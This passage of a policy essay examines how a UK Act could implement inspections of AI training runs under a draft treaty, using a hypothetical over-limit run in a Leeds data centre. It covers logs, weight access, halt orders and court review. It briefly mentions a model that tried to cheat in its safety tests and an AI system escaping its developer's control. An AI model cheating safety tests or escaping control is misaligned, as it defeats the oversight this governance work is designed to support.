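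The chip count is the easiest part. Section 25(3) gives inspectors the access promised in the treaty, and they test a random sample of the 4,000 chips. They also compare the building with its plans because, as Baker and colleagues warn, a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Belfield suggests limiting inspections to random chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. This would keep inspectors away from most trade secrets, including the bank's.

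Testing a chip interrupts its work. If each chip rents for £2 an hour, stopping all 4,000 for a day wastes £192,000. Section 28 of the 1996 Act lets the minister decide whether to repay any of this, and the minister might refuse on the grounds that rent for idle chips is a business loss. An AI Act would be fairer if it required payment when inspectors find nothing wrong.

The inspectors then ask for the activity logs, but the developer's software deletes logs after 30 days and has already begun deleting those from the declared run. Section 2(7) of the 2000 Act helps only because the developer received a notice before the run, and even then losing the records is not itself an offence. An AI Act should require every developer above a certain size to keep its logs for a fixed period, perhaps two years, with a sealed copy that it cannot alter.

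*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses secure devices attached to AI chips, which could produce sealed records that outsiders can verify. If a data centre routinely kept such records, inspectors could use them for routine checks and also after an incident, for example to compare them with a company's account of a model that tried to cheat in its safety tests. The records would reveal nothing about data centres without the devices.

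The inspectors confirm from the logs that the chips have been running one large job, which the developer labelled "customer service", for 20 days. To find out what the job is, they want to take a saved version of the model and rerun a short part of the work. The developer refuses to expose the weights, and its parent company says American export law forbids handing them over.

This refusal is an offence under section 26 unless the developer has a reasonable excuse, and a court could take months to decide whether it does. Managed access under section 5 of the 2000 Act might help, but only the government can ask for it. The draft treaty would not protect the developer much either, because it requires governments to give the inspectorate saved versions of a model on request, including the finished one.

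A clearer rule would let the developer refuse to hand over a copy if it offered an approved way to answer the inspectors' question on site. The inspectors could repeat the work in the secure area of a chip, as Scher and Thiergart suggest for model tests, and take away only the result. Refusing both would be an offence. The developer should also have to keep someone in Britain who can open the model for a test, because otherwise the subsidiary could say that only staff in California have the password.

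Section 27 of the 1996 Act makes inspectors' samples and approved equipment inviolable, so the escort could not search an approved laptop for a stolen copy of the model's weights. This protection is riskier in AI inspections than in chemical ones, because a portable drive could hold the whole model. An AI Act should let the escort enforce the draft treaty's ban on removing storage devices, but not read the inspectors' notes.

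The hospital also needs protection, because section 6(5) of the 2000 Act lets officials disclose information for the treaty's purposes despite any duty of secrecy. If inspectors came across patients' records, that clause could override the hospital's duty of confidence. An AI Act should forbid inspectors and officials from collecting other customers' data, and make them delete anything they copy by accident. Keeping AI chips in separate buildings would be safer still. The draft treaty encourages states to keep the chips apart from unrelated computers, though its drafters accept that this may be too inconvenient.

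The developer now applies to the High Court for an injunction. Section 25(9) of the 1996 Act bars one until the inspection ends, by which time a copy of the weights could have left the country. That section does not bind American courts. If the US government persuaded an American judge to forbid the parent company to cooperate, the subsidiary would have to disobey one country or the other.

A judge could instead hold a private hearing within 48 hours, limited to whether the proposed test might expose the weights. The inspectors would keep counting chips in the meantime, and the sealed logs would prevent the developer from changing its records during the delay.

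Suppose the judge approves the test, and it shows that the "customer service" job was further training of the declared model. That brings the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly a fifth over the limit. The run passed the limit around day 30, so an alarm a week earlier would have given officials a chance to prevent the breach.

Section 6(2) of the 2000 Act would let the government send these findings to the inspectorate, but Parliament could not control what happened to them afterwards. Under the draft treaty, inspectors should pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, yet the inspectorate must give the American and Chinese governments everything it receives or generates. The best protection is to put very little in the report. Other states need to know the number of chips, the unexplained hours and the result of the test, all of which can be reported without disclosing the developer's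 code.

### Stopping a training run

The computing job in Leeds is still running when the inspectors finish. A notice under section 12 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbids the use of suspect equipment, so it could require the hospital's computers to be turned off along with the developer's.

The draft treaty would let the inspectorate order a pause if monitoring revealed worrying abilities or behaviour. Under dualism, the order would bind the United Kingdom but not the developer, so an AI Act would have to let a minister or a court issue a British order to the same effect.

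ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the shutdown power that Sobel proposed for the cyber security Bill as a last resort for emergencies. Sobel urged the House of Lords to take it up in an appeal published by PoliticsHome. A power to shut down whole data centres might be necessary if an AI system had escaped its developer's control and nobody knew which computers it was using. It is far too broad for a breach of a training limit. A halt order for such a breach should stop one job, require the developer to save the model and its logs, and leave other customers' jobs running.

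A short pause is much less damaging than the demolition orders in the 1996 Act, because training can usually resume from a saved version. Companies would still object that a mistaken order could cost them a lot of money and let a competitor overtake them. But the 4,000 chips perform about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so waiting a week for a hearing would add nearly a quarter of the legal limit.

The minister should therefore be able to stop the job at once, but a judge should hold a hearing within three days. The order should lapse after seven days unless the judge extends it. This would give the company a quicker hearing than section 12 does, and make it harder for a minister to use the power against a company that had merely annoyed the government.

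Halting the work in Leeds would achieve little if the parent company could copy the saved model and finish the work abroad, so the order should let the owner cut the developer's outside connection. After a conviction, section 3 of the 1998 Act lets a court order the forfeiture and destruction of anything connected with the offence, once it has heard anyone who claims an interest. That would work for copies in Britain, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

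### A minister's signature or a standing right

The authorisation names the team and sets the boundary for each inspection, and makes a minister responsible for both. This matters more in a building shared with, say, a hospital, where somebody has to keep inspectors away from the hospital's data. A standing right of entry would let inspectors in without a minister's approval, even when the government had good reason to worry about espionage.

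But requiring a signature for each visit makes little sense if inspectors are permanently stationed at a site. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to AMC Insights (2026). These inspectors stayed outside the factories, but an AI inspector would probably need to go in. American regulators already keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, as Scher and colleagues note.

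Inspections by people may have to start before the monitoring equipment is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Weekly inspections would soon make the authorisations a formality, because a minister who signed fifty a month would probably stop reading them.

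The best compromise is to give inspectors a standing right to enter declared data centres and require an authorisation everywhere else. Unlike the owner of a declared site, the owner of an ordinary office or house does not expect inspectors, and should be able to see a document that explains who is entering and where they may go.

### What should happen when an alarm goes off

A duty to authorise an inspection of an undeclared site after an automatic alarm would remove the minister's veto and reassure other countries. It would also save time when somebody could be deleting files. Parliament has limited ministers' discretion before, for example in section 4 of the 2018 Act, on replacing the Euratom agreements.

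The difficulty is false alarms. Suppose one site in 1,000 breaks the rules in a given month, and a detector catches 95 per cent of breaches but also goes off at 1 per cent of honest sites. Among 100,000 sites, it would produce 95 genuine alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91 per cent of alarms would be false. A strict duty would send inspectors to many innocent companies, and a hostile government might learn to set off the alarm at a competitor's laboratory.

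An alarm should therefore freeze the logs automatically and give the site a few hours to explain. If the explanation did not satisfy the inspectorate, the minister would have to authorise a visit within 24 hours, or give a judge specific reasons for refusing. The government could still stop an inspection that threatened national security, but not by leaving the authorisation unsigned.

### Court review when monitoring never ends

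Under the 1996 Act, a company can take its case to court when the inspection ends. The draft treaty requires "continuous on-site verification", so a court could read the same clause in an AI Act as postponing the case for as long as the data centre stayed open. That would look much more like the complete exclusion of the courts that Lord Carnwath criticised in *Privacy International*.

Supporters of a strict bar can point out that 4,000 chips need 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a company could have the monitors turned off during its court case, it might finish the run before the judge decided. The CTBTO guide warns states against adding anything to their laws that could delay inspectors, but accepts that some constitutions require a judge's approval. It suggests a fast-track procedure instead of the usual one for search warrants.

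An AI Act could let a company sue at any time but leave the monitors running until the final judgment. Accepting them during the case seems a fair condition for being allowed to train large models. The court could seal the disputed data and release it to the inspectorate only if the company lost. For short-notice visits, the older bar on court challenges would still make sense with a fixed limit, perhaps 14 days.

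### Fines or prison for obstruction

The threat of prison would give the people who hold the passwords a strong personal reason to cooperate, which a fine on a rich developer would not.

It could also punish the wrong people. An engineer in Leeds might face prison for following orders from California, while the executive who gave them stayed there. Honest employees sometimes delete logs by accident, and the CTBTO's model Act would make even negligent obstruction an offence, though it leaves the penalty to each state. If a mistake with a storage setting could lead to prison, developers might struggle to hire people to manage their logs in Britain.

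Deliberately destroying logs, deceiving inspectors, disabling a monitor or defying a halt order should carry a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Parliament already allows that sentence for lying to an IAEA inspector. Less serious obstruction should lead to a fine, with a separate penalty for the company based on its worldwide turnover.

A British court might struggle to collect that money from a foreign parent company. It could more easily order the data centre's owner to stop serving the developer. That order would hurt the developer immediately and would not require another country's help.

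### A new Act or wider powers for existing regulators

Amending existing laws would probably be quicker than passing a new one. Ofcom and the Information Commissioner already employ inspectors, and companies know their procedures. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for frontier AI safety. It also describes a debate about whether to create one soon or to give ministers interim powers and leave the regulator to a later bill.

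Amending existing Acts would be awkward because each regulator's powers serve a different purpose. Parliament would have to add a treaty purpose to several Acts, along with provisions for foreign inspectors, immunities and sending findings abroad. Three teams might then inspect the same data centre, each entitled to see a different part of the same computer.

Parliament could avoid most of this by passing a short new Act for the international powers and leaving the domestic work to an existing regulator. It divided nuclear safeguards in a similar way, with separate Acts for the IAEA's inspectors and the ONR's. Ofcom is the obvious candidate for AI because it is due to regulate data centres, though it would have to hire people who understand training runs.

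### Is it too early to legislate?

One objection to an AI inspection Act is that there is no treaty for it to implement. Parliament would have to guess what inspectors needed to see, and might commit the country to checks that other states later rejected. Developers could also move their work to countries without such a law.

The 1998 Act on nuclear tests does not answer the objection, even though the UK Parliament passed it before the treaty was in force and keeping it in reserve has cost very little. The drafters had a finished treaty text, adopted eighteen months earlier, so section 5 could simply refer to its inspection provisions. An AI Act passed today could not do the same, because there is no AI treaty text to refer to.

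The 1998 Act is also out of date. Its published text still contains a section amending the Army Act 1955 and two similar laws, all three of which Parliament has since replaced. A minister who wanted to use the Act would have to update it first. An AI Act would probably go out of date much faster, especially if it mentioned a particular chip.

An AI Act could start its domestic duties immediately and leave its international powers until later if its commencement clause allowed different dates for different purposes, as section 12 of the 2000 Act does. Section 15 of the 1998 Act brings the whole Act into force on "such day" as the minister chooses, with no express power to start different parts at different times. This may help to explain why even the ban on nuclear explosions has never come into force.

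The domestic duties would be useful even if states never agreed on a treaty. With registration, the government would know where the large groups of chips are, and investigators could use sealed logs after an accident. The ONR's experience also suggests that a new inspectorate needs time to learn. Belfield notes that the IAEA's model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the agency was founded, so the IAEA did a good deal of useful work before states settled the rules. This history also suggests that Parliament cannot write the final rules now.

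Waiting for a treaty before doing anything is also risky. If Parliament took as long as it did over the test-ban treaty, the Act would come eighteen months after the agreement. At the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by about 80 per cent in that time, and some of the agreed limits would already be too high.

Parliament should therefore first pass an Act covering only the domestic half, which is registration, record-keeping, inspections by a British regulator, and halt orders approved by a judge. This Act should not let ministers admit inspectors under any future treaty, because MPs could object that it gave ministers a blank cheque, as they did with the 2018 Act. A second, shorter Act could grant inspectors access once the treaty's text was available.

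A country that already had a register of chips could spend the draft treaty's 120-day registration period checking it.
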